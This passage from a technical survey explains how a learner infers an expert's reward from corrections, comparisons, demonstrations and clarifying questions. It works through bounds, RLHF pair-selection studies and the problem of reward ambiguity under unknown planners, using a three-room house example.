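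The two findings are compatible if it matters how much space the expert has to move. An expert walled into a corner can reveal something about only a few squares, and one who can't move at all reveals nothing. In a follow-up experiment, Kleine Buening and colleagues kept walls away from the starting corner so that random mazes wouldn't block the expert in.

The inference also depends on how the learner models the expert. An optimal expert with nothing to gain might stand still or walk in circles, and the learner could not conclude from either that the squares have equal value. A person in the same position might spend the whole demonstration looking for a way out.

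### Learning from corrections

Amin and colleagues study a learner that cannot choose its tasks. Each task has a known environment and a known task reward $R$, and the expert wants to maximise the sum of $R$ and their own unknown reward $\theta^*$. In their example of a self-driving car, $R$ might reward parallel parking, while $\theta^*$ covers general courtesy, such as not boxing in the cars on either side.

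The learner proposes a policy for each task. If the policy falls short of the best one by no more than $\epsilon$ per step, the expert accepts it. Otherwise it counts as a mistake, and the expert demonstrates the best policy. The tasks can come in any order, even one an adversary picks.

Amin and colleagues describe each policy by a vector $x$, the discounted share of time it spends in each state. Its value is then $(\theta^* + R) \cdot x$. One state serves as a reference with reward 0, which leaves $d$ unknown rewards, each between −1 and 1. The learner keeps an ellipsoid that contains the true reward and acts as if its centre $c$ were correct. Suppose the learner's policy is $x$ and the expert's correction is $x^*$. The correction is better by more than $\epsilon$ under the true reward, but it is no better under $c$, or the learner would have chosen it:

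$$(\theta^* + R)\cdot(x^* - x) > \epsilon, \qquad (c + R)\cdot(x^* - x) \le 0$$

Subtracting the second inequality from the first removes the task reward:

$$(\theta^* - c)\cdot(x^* - x) > \epsilon$$

The true reward therefore lies on a known side of a cut through the centre. The learner discards the other half, draws the smallest ellipsoid around the remaining half, and uses the new centre in the next task.

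In the three-room house, let C be the reference, so the true rewards for A and B are 1 and 0.4. The learner starts with an estimate of 0 for both, and we assume it breaks ties in favor of C. There are no task rewards.

| Task | Learner goes to | Expert goes to | New estimate for A | New estimate for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rooms open | C | A | 0.47 | 0 |
| A locked | C | B | 0.47 | 0.54 |
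| All rooms open | B | A | 0.73 | 0.29 |

The third mistake is avoidable. The expert's first correction had already shown that A is the best room, but the algorithm compares the expert's policy only with the learner's own choice, so it inferred just that A is better than C. It also learns nothing when the expert accepts a policy, although acceptance shows that the policy is within $\epsilon$ of the best. These simplifications make the algorithm easy to analyse but cause some mistakes.

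### How many mistakes to expect

Each mistake shrinks the ellipsoid's volume by a factor of at least $e^{-1/(2(d+1))}$, and a small ball of rewards close to the true one always survives. Comparing the volume of this ball with the initial volume limits the number of mistakes to

$$2d(d+1)\ln\frac{4\sqrt{d}}{\epsilon}$$

For the house, with $\epsilon = 0.1$, this is 48. With ten unknown rewards and $\epsilon = 0.01$, it is 1,571, regardless of the number of tasks.

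Amin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid all mistakes. In their proof, an adversary draws each true reward at random and then asks about one state at a time. The adversary sets the task reward so that, given everything the learner knows, either answer is equally likely to be right. The learner is therefore wrong about half the time, and each answer halves the remaining range for that state. With ten unknown rewards and $\epsilon = 0.01$, this forces at least 12.5 mistakes on average. The lower bound grows only in proportion to $d$, while the upper bound grows roughly with $d^2$.

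The adversary in effect runs the binary search that an active learner would run. $d$ appears in the bound because the adversary tests one state per task, whereas an active learner can test every state in the same task.

Counting mistakes treats a disastrous policy the same as one that barely misses the threshold. Later work limits the total loss instead. *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms* (Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2021) considers a map service that recommends a route and then records which one the user takes. An ellipsoid method may soon find a cut close to the true preferences, but its later recommendations can still be poor. The paper's method uses the centre of gravity of a slightly enlarged feasible set, and its total loss over $T$ rounds is on the order of $d \log T$.

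More recent algorithms remove the dependence on $T$. In *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (2026), Sakaue gives an algorithm whose total loss is on the order of $\sqrt{d}$ if the user always makes the best choice. Gupta and colleagues had already reached this rate. If no single recommendation can lose more than 1, one version of the guarantee limits the total loss to $20\lceil\sqrt{d}\,\rceil$, or 80 for ten unknown preferences. Sakaue's main algorithm also allows for users who choose badly, with a penalty that grows with the square root of the value they lose by doing so.

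Apart from that extension, these guarantees require the expert to show the best option. Gollapudi and colleagues also consider a user who sees a short list of recommendations and takes any option at least as good as the best one on it. With two recommendations per round and a very large number of possible routes, they construct cases where every algorithm's loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds until it is exponential in $d$. A correction that only improves on the recommendations can therefore be far less useful than one that shows the best option.

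### Correcting single actions

Users rarely demonstrate a complete policy. Amin and colleagues therefore also consider an expert who watches the learner act and objects when it takes an action more than $\epsilon$ worse than the best one. The expert then demonstrates what to do from that state, because a fresh demonstration from the beginning might never reach it.

A single demonstration can be unrepresentative because of chance events, so the learner averages a batch of corrections before making each cut. This multiplies the bound on mistakes by roughly $1/\epsilon^2$, which is 10,000 for $\epsilon = 0.01$.

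In either version, the expert has to check everything the learner does. Amin and colleagues consider this reasonable because the expert only has to answer yes or no, and because a shortfall the expert doesn't notice arguably isn't a mistake. This defence is fair if the aim is to avoid surprising the expert, but less convincing if the learner can do damage that nobody notices until later.

### Few mistakes, wrong reward

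After its third correction in the house, the learner ranks the rooms correctly. It will make no more mistakes in the open house or with any one room locked. But its estimate for A is still 0.73 instead of 1, and will stay at 0.73 if the learner only gets these tasks.

The error would show up in a different task. If being in A had a penalty of 0.48 per step, A would be worth 0.52 to the expert and B 0.4. The learner would value A at 0.25 and B at 0.29, so it would go to B and lose 0.12 per step. That loss would count as a mistake under a threshold of 0.1, and the correction would improve the estimate.

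A bound on mistakes therefore doesn't limit how far the learner's estimate can be from the true reward. A learner can most easily make few mistakes when it faces the same task every day, but that is also when it learns least. Amin and colleagues prove a partial converse. If no possible task could cause the learner another mistake, however it breaks ties, then its reward estimate for every state is within $\epsilon$ of the truth. But a learner that can't choose its tasks can't make this condition hold, and it can't tell whether its mistakes have stopped because it knows the reward or because its tasks have become repetitive.

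### A fixed environment with adjustable bonuses

Amin and colleagues also consider letting the learner choose the task reward while the environment stays fixed. The learner sets the task reward to $-c$ to cancel $c$, its estimate of the expert's reward. If the estimate were right, the expert would be indifferent between all policies, so any clear preference shows that the estimate is wrong.

This works only if the expert's choices make enough difference to where the expert spends time. Amin and colleagues measure this with a diversity score called the spread. Put the vectors $x$ for $K$ policies side by side as the columns of a matrix $X$, and subtract the average column from each. The spread is the $d$-th largest singular value of the result, which measures how much the policies differ in the direction where they differ least. If it is above zero, on the order of $d^2 \log(d/\epsilon)$ tasks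 can bring every estimate to within

$$\frac{\epsilon\sqrt{(K-1)/2}}{\text{spread}(X)}$$

of the truth.

In the house example, the expert has three policies of going to one room and staying there. With C as the reference, their vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). The spread is 0.58, so the learner can find the rewards for A and B to within about $1.7\epsilon$. If the doors sent the expert to a random room nine times out of ten, the policies would differ only a tenth as much. The spread would fall to 0.058, and the learner would be guaranteed to find the rewards only to within about $17\epsilon$. If the expert had no influence over where they went, the spread would be zero and the learner could not learn anything about the rewards from any choice of bonuses.

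The number of policies $K$ can be enormous, but the result also holds for any selection of them, so the learner can use a few that differ widely. A more serious limitation is that the proof relies on luck in how ties are broken. When the learner's estimate and the task reward cancel out, every policy looks equally good to the learner, and the proof assumes that it happens to propose the worst one, which the expert is sure to correct. A learner that could identify the worst policy would already know much of what it was trying to learn. The theorem therefore shows that the reward can be identified from bonuses alone in a sufficiently varied environment, but it doesn't provide a procedure guaranteed to do so.

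## Asking the expert to compare outcomes

The learner can't tell by observation whether an optimal expert prefers B to C unless someone locks A. It could instead show the expert a recording of a step spent in B and one of a step spent in C, and ask which is better. The expert can compare the two even though no optimal policy would stay in either room while A is open.

A demonstration shows which of the available actions the expert chose, but that choice also depends on each action's later consequences. In a comparison, the learner chooses both recordings and how long they run. It can therefore ask about a single step and leave out what would have followed, provided both recordings show the expert everything that matters.

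### One step in each room

Skalse and colleagues worked out what a learner can infer from comparisons of fragments, which are stretches of a path of any finite length. If the expert's judgements follow the Boltzmann model, the probability of choosing fragment $\zeta_1$ over fragment $\zeta_2$ is

$$\frac{\exp(\beta G(\zeta_1))}{\exp(\beta G(\zeta_1)) + \exp(\beta G(\zeta_2))}$$

where $G$ is the discounted sum of the rewards within the fragment. The log-odds of the choice, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, then equal $\beta$ times the gap between the two sums. For single steps in the three-room house and an expert with $\beta = 2$, this gives:

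| Comparison | Gap in reward | How often the expert picks the first | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or C | 1 | 88% | 2.0 |
| B or C | 0.4 | 69% | 0.8 |
| A or B | 0.6 | 77% | 1.2 |

The learner sees only the percentages, but it can calculate the log-odds from them. B's lead over C is 0.8/2.0 = 0.4 times A's lead over C, so if C counts as 0 and A as 1, B is worth 0.4. The learner doesn't need to know $\beta$ for this, because $\beta$ cancels in the ratio. If it knows $\beta$, it can also recover the size of each lead.

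The learner also needs far fewer answers to rank B and C. About ten comparisons of the two give as much confidence as the 32 or so answers it needed when it could only ask what an expert with $\beta = 5$ would do in a room. Measuring B's exact position takes more answers. With 100 answers to each of the first two questions in the table, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.12, and with 1,000 answers to each it is still about 0.04.

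An expert who never makes mistakes would always pick A over C, B over C and A over B. These answers reveal only the order of the rooms, so the rewards (1, 0.9, 0) would fit them just as well. As with demonstrations, a learner can therefore find out more from an expert who sometimes makes mistakes.

### What if the mistakes follow another pattern?

Skalse and colleagues warn that this advantage depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. Suppose the expert presses the wrong button 10% of the time, whatever the options. The log-odds are then 2.2 for every pair. A learner that asked only about A against C and B against C would conclude that A and B are equally good.

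The learner could catch the error by also asking the expert to compare A with B. Under the Boltzmann model, the log-odds for A over B and B over C must add up to the log-odds for A over C, as they do in the table (1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0). With constant errors, the log-odds are 2.2 for all three comparisons, so the first two add up to 4.4 instead of 2.2.

Other departures from the model do less harm. If the expert's errors came from a normal distribution, and the expert still picked A over C 88% of the time, the expert would pick B over C about 68% of the time. The learner would then place B at 0.38 instead of 0.4.

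### Longer fragments, whole paths and lotteries

The theorems of Skalse and colleagues cover several kinds of comparison, all within one environment. They assume that the learner knows the environment and the discount, and also $\beta$ when the expert is noisy.

| What the expert compares | Kind of expert | What unlimited answers leave undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| Fragments | Boltzmann | Only rewards for transitions that can't happen |
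| Whole paths from a starting state | Boltzmann | Rewards for unreachable transitions, and potential shaping with the same potential in every starting state |
| Fragments | Error-free | At least the scale and the rewards for impossible transitions; in some environments, everything except the order of the rewards and which are zero |
| Whole paths from a starting state | Error-free | At least the scale, the shaping described above and the rewards for unreachable transitions |
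| Lotteries over whole paths | Error-free | Exactly the scale, the shaping described above and the rewards for unreachable transitions |

The first row gives a much stronger result than any for behaviour in a single environment. No demonstration in the open house could distinguish the true rewards from the shaped rewards with a potential of 5 on B, but the learner can now ask the expert to compare a step from C into B with a step that stays in C. Under the true rewards, both steps earn nothing, so the expert picks each half the time. Under the shaped rewards, the step into B earns 4.5, and an expert with $\beta = 2$ would pick it more than 99.9% of the time.

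Comparing whole paths may not reveal this difference, because shaping changes a path's value only by the potential of its starting room. If every path starts in C, the expert's answers don't depend on the potential on B. Comparing paths that start in B with paths that start in other rooms does reveal it.

Comparing fragments also removes S′-redistribution, since the expert judges what happened rather than the average over what might have happened. But the first row still leaves out impossible transitions, such as using a reliable door from B to A and ending up in C. A learner could describe that event and ask about it, but the theorem doesn't cover such queries.

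The result also relies on very flexible questions. To find out whether the reward for a step in C is above zero, the learner has to compare fragments of unequal length, such as two steps in C with one. Skalse and colleagues also allow comparisons with an empty fragment, in which nothing happens, and it isn't obvious how to ask a person such a question.

Longer fragments matter most with an error-free expert. In the house, the learner can compare staying in B with a path of the same length that divides its time between A and C:

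| Alternative to staying in B | Share of discounted time in A | Expert's choice | Remaining range for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, then A | 0.474 | The alternative | 0 to 0.474 |
| A, then C twice | 0.369 | Staying in B | 0.369 to 0.474 |
| A, then C three times, then A | 0.404 | The alternative | 0.369 to 0.404 |

These paths serve the same purpose as Amin and Singh's gambles, but use shares of time instead of probabilities. Longer paths allow finer divisions, so a perfect expert could place B as precisely as the learner likes. A noisy expert with $\beta = 2$, however, would answer the last question in the table correctly only 51% of the time.

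This method fails if the environment contains only short paths. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give an example with a single decision. A safe action earns 0, while a risky one is equally likely to lead to a win or a loss of 10. The risky action is better if the win earns 11, but not if it earns 9. In both cases, an error-free expert ranks the win above the safe outcome and the safe outcome above the loss, so the learner can't tell which action is right.

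The learner can solve the problem by asking about lotteries. The expert compares the safe outcome with an even chance of the win or the loss, and the answer shows directly which action is better. The learner can turn any of Amin and Singh's gambles into a question without building it into the environment. But the expert then has to weigh hypothetical odds correctly, which may be harder than acting in a familiar house.

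### Do people judge outcomes or decisions?

All of this assumes that people compare fragments by adding up the rewards they contain. Knox and colleagues call this sum the partial return and argue that it is a poor model of human judgement. In one of their examples, one fragment shows a car speeding towards a brick wall it hasn't hit yet, and another shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The second fragment has the lower sum because of the scrape, but most people would presumably say it went better.

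Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by regret, meaning how far the decisions in a fragment fall short of the best ones:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

The two models can predict opposite preferences in the three-room house. Compare a step that leaves A for C with a step that leaves C for A. The first earns 1 and the second earns 0, so an expert who judges by summed reward prefers the first. But leaving A is a mistake with a regret of 0.9, and leaving C is the best action there. An expert who judges by regret, with $\beta = 2$, would prefer the second step 86% of the time. If the learner assumed that this expert was adding up rewards, it would conclude that C is better than A.

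Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always determine the set of optimal policies, with or without noise. This is because the fragments that no other fragment beats are those with zero regret, and these contain exactly the optimal actions.

They also describe three situations where comparisons based on sums fail to determine the optimal policies. The first is when the expert makes no errors in its answers, as in the example of the risky action. The second is when a task can end after different numbers of steps. Suppose each step towards a goal has a reward of −1. If the reward were +1 instead, the best policy would be to avoid the goal forever, but comparisons between fragments of equal length would be the same. The third is when the fragments are single steps and the learner doesn't know the discount, since the discount doesn't affect comparisons between single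 steps. Skalse and colleagues avoid the last two problems by allowing fragments of different lengths and assuming a known discount.

If people compare outcomes by regret, however, and their answers follow the Boltzmann model with a known $\beta$, the answers reveal only how much worse each action is than the best one. A Boltzmann-rational expert's policy already reveals this, so potential shaping and S′-redistribution are again undetermined. Comparisons therefore identify more of the reward than behaviour does only if people can judge what happened rather than the quality of the decisions.

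To see which model fits real people better, Knox and colleagues recruited participants online and taught them a delivery game on a 10 by 10 grid, with rewards expressed in dollars. After excluding participants who hadn't understood the task, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. The regret model predicted these better than the sum-of-rewards model, with an average loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62, but neither was close to predicting every answer, as guessing gives a loss of 0.69.

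With small sets of comparisons, the regret model also led to a nearly optimal policy more often than the older model did, while with large sets both models always did. These results may overstate how well the older model performs, because Knox and colleagues had collected part of the data specifically to help it. Without that part, the older model produced policies that were worse than acting at random.

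The participants had also learned the game well enough to recognise many good and bad moves, as the regret model requires. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by either standard, and training or interface design may influence which one they use.

### Choosing which pair to show

A learner that can ask the expert to compare any two paths has an enormous number of questions to choose from. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) examines two ways to choose among them. The learner keeps a probability distribution over rewards and chooses each question greedily.

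Volume removal resembles Amin and Singh's greedy rule. When answers are noisy, though, no answer rules out a reward completely. The learner instead multiplies the probability of each reward by the chance that an expert with that reward would give the answer, and it counts how much total probability disappears. On average this is

$$1 - \sum_q P(q)^2$$

where $P(q)$ is the probability the learner assigns to answer $q$. The score is highest when the learner considers all the answers equally likely.

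Bıyık and colleagues point out that a question with two identical options always gets the highest possible score. As in Bajgar and colleagues' jail, the answer is unpredictable but teaches the learner nothing. Information gain avoids this by subtracting the expert's own uncertainty:

$$H(q) - \mathbb{E}_{R}\big[H(q \mid R)\big]$$

The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the reward. For a learner that considers (1, 0.4, 0) and (1, 0, 0.9) equally likely and asks an expert with $\beta = 2$, the scores for single-step questions are:

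| Question | Volume removal | Information gain, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| A or A | 0.50 | 0 |
| B or C | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| A or C | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| A or B | 0.29 | 0.02 |

Identical options are easy to exclude, but nearly identical ones cause the same problem. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a car that is learning how fast to merge and asks whether its owner prefers 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour. Hardly anyone could answer reliably. Such questions score low on information gain, so a learner that selects questions by this measure tends to ask ones that are easier for people to answer, even when ease isn't a separate goal.

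Their user studies support this. Fifteen people compared paths in two simulations, one of driving and one of a robot tossing an object into baskets, and 12 people did so with a physical robot arm. For each task, each person answered 15 questions from each rule, in random order. They rated the information-gain questions as significantly easier in all three tasks. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour the robot had learned from those questions.

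### Combining comparisons with demonstrations

A comparison between two options provides at most one bit of information, while a demonstration can provide much more. Bıyık and colleagues therefore start with demonstrations and use comparisons to refine the result. In simulations of driving, a lunar landing and a robot arm, a learner with one demonstration and ten comparisons did as well as learners with no demonstration and 30, 35 and 20 comparisons, respectively.

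Three demonstrations helped more than one in the landing task, but they slowed the learner down in the robot-arm task, where good demonstrations are harder to give. Poor ones made the learner confident in the wrong reward.

In a further study, 15 people trained the physical arm twice, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration followed by 15 comparisons, which the learner chose by volume removal. Participants thought the arm did the task better with the second method and said they would rather use that method again. With demonstrations alone, the arm had often learned to give too much weight to avoiding an obstacle, and it sometimes didn't reach for the goal when the obstacle was closer to it in the test. But participants didn't find the comparisons significantly easier than the demonstrations, and several complained about waiting about 45 seconds for each question.

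The order of demonstrations and questions matters because the learner can adapt only the questions to what it has already seen. Bıyık and colleagues prove that asking questions first can't give the learner more information than starting with demonstrations. The argument is clearest for a single question. In a longer series, choosing the best next question each time isn't always the best plan overall, but starting with demonstrations still did better in their simulations, by a small but consistent margin.

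These experiments show that a demonstration speeds up learning, but they don't show that it identifies anything comparisons can't. If the expert's judgements follow the Boltzmann model and the learner can ask about any fragment, comparisons would eventually determine everything a demonstration in the same environment could show.

Combining other kinds of evidence can also reduce what remains undetermined in the limit. Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens whenever each source can rule out some reward that the other can't. For the risky action, error-free comparisons show that the loss is worse than the safe outcome, but not whether the win is worth 9 or 11. A demonstration shows whether the risk is worth taking, but not which of its two outcomes is the bad one. With both sources, the learner can determine which outcome is bad and whether the risk is worth taking. Skalse and colleagues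 add that most sources leave similar things undetermined within one environment, so evidence from several environments may help more than another kind of evidence from the same one.

### Comparisons for language models

Developers also use comparisons to fine-tune language models, a process known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A judge sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers usually model the judge with the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$, which is called the Bradley–Terry model in this setting. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't affect the comparisons, so they can't determine that amount, but this is harmless because the language model doesn't choose its prompts.

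Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) note in *ActiveUltraFeedback* that standard methods treat the collected comparisons as a fixed dataset. Whoever built such a dataset asked for every judgement in it but didn't choose the pairs based on what the learner still didn't know, so the evidence is elicited but not adaptive.

Melikidze and colleagues built an adaptive alternative. For each prompt, 30 language models each write a response. A reward model predicts how good each response is and how uncertain that prediction is, and a selection rule picks two responses for a judge, also a large language model, to compare. The reward model then learns from the new judgements before the next batch.

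The table's first column of scores shows how much the resulting datasets improved a language model, averaged over four benchmarks, and the second shows how much they improved a separately trained reward model. Melikidze and colleagues consider differences below 0.008 in the first column and 0.02 in the second too small to be meaningful.

| Rule for choosing the pair | Language model | Reward model |
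|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison (InfoMax) | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two responses that may be the best (DTS) | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| One that may be the best, one that may be the worst (DRTS) | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Always the same large and small model (DeltaQwen) | +0.137 | +0.100 |

The two rules designed to find a large gap in quality, DRTS and DeltaUCB, did much better than random choice. Language models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of their comparisons outperformed models trained on 60,000 random ones. The older active rules, InfoMax and DTS, did worse than random choice for the language model.

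DeltaQwen gave the best result for the language model. It pairs a response from a large model with one from a small model and assumes that the large model's is better, so it isn't adaptive and needs no judge. This suggests that most of the improvement came from clear contrasts between good and bad responses, and that adaptivity contributed little. The same rule was the worst for the reward model, which seems to need more variety. Random choice was already strong for the reward model, and the best active rule improved on it by about a fifth.

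Villin and colleagues found that close decisions are the most informative. Such decisions help a learner measure the difference between two rewards. Large gaps still work well in fine-tuning because the goal is different. Fine-tuning uses each pair as an example of what to do and what to avoid, and a clear example is less likely to be wrong.

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found no consistent benefit from actively choosing comparisons. They fine-tuned models with up to 7 billion parameters to be harmless, helpful or good at following instructions. Their active rule picked the prompts where the model was least certain of its response, and then the pairs with the largest predicted gap in reward. The resulting models won comparisons about as often as those trained on random pairs, but each training cycle took about 20 times as long.

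Active choice did help in one case where training was unstable. When Oh and colleagues trained the small model Gemma-2B for harmlessness on random pairs, some runs collapsed, and the model's average score on general benchmarks fell by about 10 or 12 points, depending on the judge. With active choice, the score hardly changed. The effect was much smaller for stronger models.

Both studies tried rules that favour large gaps, so the difference in results may come from the responses on offer. Melikidze and colleagues could choose among responses from 30 models of very different quality. Oh and colleagues took all their candidates from the model in training, and choosing carefully among them may have offered little benefit. Even their random learner was adaptive in a limited sense, because earlier judgements changed the model that generated the next responses. They also tested only one active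 rule. Both studies used AI judges, so neither shows how well these rules work with human answers.

### Questions in words

Language models can also ask people in ordinary language what they want, and the answer can contain far more than one bit. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained a model to ask such questions before writing a description for an image generator. They took detailed image descriptions, removed some of the details and rewarded the model for recovering them by questioning a simulated user.

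When allowed one question per missing detail, the trained model recovered 78% of the details, compared with 28% for the same model before training. Without questions, both recovered only about 14%, so the training improved the model's questions, not its guesses.

The improvement carried over to people. In a preregistered study, 76 participants tried to reproduce a picture they could see by answering as many of a model's questions as they liked. They answered an average of 2.8 questions per picture with the trained model and 4.9 with an untrained version of the same model, and the trained model's results were closer to the original. Its questions were about 21 words longer, but each round still took less time. The comparison shows that choosing questions well matters, but not how much of the benefit depends on adapting each question to earlier answers.

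The participants also had a fixed target in front of them. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similar simplification by testing its questioner on simulated users with complete written profiles. The questioner asks up to ten questions, and a simulated user whose profile doesn't cover a topic reports no preference. Real people may not have decided what they want before someone asks.

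Answering questions can also make people check the result less carefully. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people recommendations for everyday decisions, some of which broke a stated requirement. People who had first answered two clarifying questions accepted 52% of the flawed recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% for those who had answered none. They also spent an average of 55 seconds reading, compared with 81. Acceptance is therefore weaker evidence that a learner has understood the expert's reward if the learner asked questions first.

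## When the model of the expert is wrong or unknown

Suppose the rewards for A, B and C are (0, 0.6, 1) and the expert wants to collect as little reward as possible. This expert goes to A and stays there, or settles in B if A is locked. They accept the same gambles as an expert who maximises (1, 0.4, 0), and they give the same answers when they compare two recordings of equal length. An expert who minimises (−1, −0.4, 0) matches that maximiser exactly, even when the recordings differ in length.

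Hardly anyone would seriously propose the contrary expert as a model of a real person, but the methods described so far exclude it by assuming a rule for how rewards lead to choices, not from evidence.

### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this problem into a general argument. They describe the expert as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which maps a reward function to a policy and contains all the expert's reasoning, mistakes and biases. The learner sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$, and has to infer both $R$ and $p$ from it. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the learner knows this policy in every situation, so the difficulty doesn't come from a shortage of data.

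Any reward function is compatible with any policy if the learner doesn't know how the expert plans. For example, if the expert's policy is to go to A, a planner that ignores the reward and always returns "go to A" produces that policy under every reward function. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function. Whatever policy the learner adopts, there is some reward under which it loses at least half of the most that any policy could lose under any reward.

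A planner that ignores the reward seems absurd, and the natural response is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Any pair that fits can generate the policy, by applying the planner to the reward, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But a short program can build each of the following pairs from the policy, which puts them among the simplest possible:

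| Planner | Reward | What it means in the house |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and returns the observed policy | 0 for everything | The expert goes to A out of habit and wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action in the policy, 0 for the rest | The expert enjoys the act of going to A and never looks ahead |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action in the policy, 0 for the rest | The expert hates going to A and always does what they hate |

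Preferring simpler explanations doesn't determine the sign of the reward either. Reversing both the planner and the reward gives the same policy and adds only two minus signs to the program, so a sensible account of the expert is about as simple as its opposite.

The last step is a conjecture that any account people would find reasonable is more complex than the odd pairs in the table. A reasonable account has to include many details about biases, such as why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. People from different cultures also explain the same behaviour differently, which suggests that a reasonable account contains information that isn't in the policy. These are good reasons to believe the conjecture, but they don't prove it. The argument also depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, because someone who already knew the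 right pair could design a language in which it has the shortest program. If the conjecture is false, the odd pairs lose their advantage, but the problem of the sign remains.

### Can the learner ask its way out?

Amin and Singh showed that observing an optimal expert in enough environments can resolve the ambiguity about its reward. More environments can't resolve the ambiguity that comes from not knowing the expert's planner, because the policy in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument already specifies what the expert does in every environment. Queries don't help on their own either, since an answer is another action, and some planner would produce it whatever the reward. In the Boltzmann model of comparisons, for example, changing $\beta$ from 2 to −2 and reversing the sign of every reward difference leaves the probability of each answer unchanged.

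A known bonus or penalty can distinguish the ordinary expert from the contrary one, who seeks low rewards, but only if the learner knows whether it raises or lowers the expert's reward. With A locked, a penalty of 0.6 per step for staying in B makes the ordinary expert leave for C. The same penalty should make B even more attractive to the contrary expert. But if the contrary expert counts it as +0.6, B is now worth 1.2 and C is worth 1, so the contrary expert also leaves for C.

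The learner therefore needs information about the expert that doesn't come from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, meaning a belief about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. They point out that people judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree, so people must share such assumptions.

The assumptions may be modest. If the learner knows the expert would rather be in A than C, and that the expert applies the same rule to every pair of rooms, it can rule out the contrary expert and use comparisons to learn the rest. It could also take the expert's words at face value. Saying "I'd rather be in B than in C" is behaviour too, and some planner would produce it whatever the expert wanted. But if the learner assumes the expert is sincere and uses the words as other people do, it can infer the sign of the reward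 from that one sentence. It still can't tell which biases affect the expert's other choices.

An observer could also look at how the expert decides. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Her hand loses to only one of the hands Bob could hold, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and be relying on her cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and be relying on his confidence. Showing her Bob's cards before she decides would separate the two explanations if she acts sensibly on what she wants. Without that assumption, an observer could still examine her decision procedure. If she wants the money, it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above half. If she wants to flatter Bob, it estimates the chance from his behaviour and calls if it is below half. But the observer has to know what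 each quantity in the procedure stands for, which is far harder to establish for a brain than for a program with labelled variables.

### Limits on how bad a demonstrator can be

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* uses an assumption that is weaker than a full model of the expert. Each demonstrator $k$ comes with a number $\epsilon_k$, the most by which their behaviour falls short of the best possible, per step. The learner doesn't have to know how the mistakes arise. It keeps every reward $r$ that satisfies

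$$\text{SubOpt}(r, d_k) \le \epsilon_k \quad \text{for all } k$$

where $d_k$ is the share of discounted time that demonstrator $k$ spends on each state and action.

Suppose the rewards in the house depend on the room and lie between 0 and 1. One demonstrator starts in A and stays there, with a limit of 0.1. Under the contrary expert's reward of (0, 0.6, 1), this demonstrator falls short by 1 per step, so the learner can discard that reward. A second demonstrator starts in B and stays there, with a limit of 0.6 if we ignore the single step it would take to reach A. This limit allows (1, 0.4, 0), under which they fall short by exactly 0.6, but rules out (1, 0, 0.9), under which they fall short by 1. The second demonstrator never behaves well, but they show the learner that B's reward is within 0.6 of the best room's, which an optimal expert in the open house never could.

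The learner's conclusions depend on the limits. If the second limit were 0.5, the learner would discard the true reward, and if it were 1, the demonstration would rule out nothing. Whoever sets the limit has to know something about what the demonstrator wants, so the limit is also a normative assumption.

The paper proves that if the limits on the demonstrators are tight enough and their behaviour is varied enough, the learner can get arbitrarily close to the rewards that fit an optimal expert, even if none of the demonstrators is nearly optimal. It also constructs cases where the maximum-entropy method and a method based on ranking the demonstrators keep a fixed error, while a learner that uses the limits can make its error arbitrarily small with the same data.

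### Models that are only slightly wrong

Most methods assume a particular model of how the expert plans, though nobody expects it to be exactly right. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which mistakes are harmless. Suppose a learner would infer a good enough reward if its model were correct. It will still do so with a different expert exactly when that expert, whatever its reward, behaves as the model predicts for some equivalent reward. A wrong value of $\beta$ is therefore harmless as long as its sign is right. For example, an expert with $\beta = 2$ and rewards (1, 0.4, 0) behaves like one with $\beta = 1$ and rewards (2, 0.8, 0), so a learner that assumes $\beta = 1$ still ranks all policies correctly.

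Other mistakes can be much worse. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in the opposite order. If the learner's discount differs at all from the expert's, or if the learner is wrong about the dynamics, none of the three standard models can guarantee a distance below 0.5.

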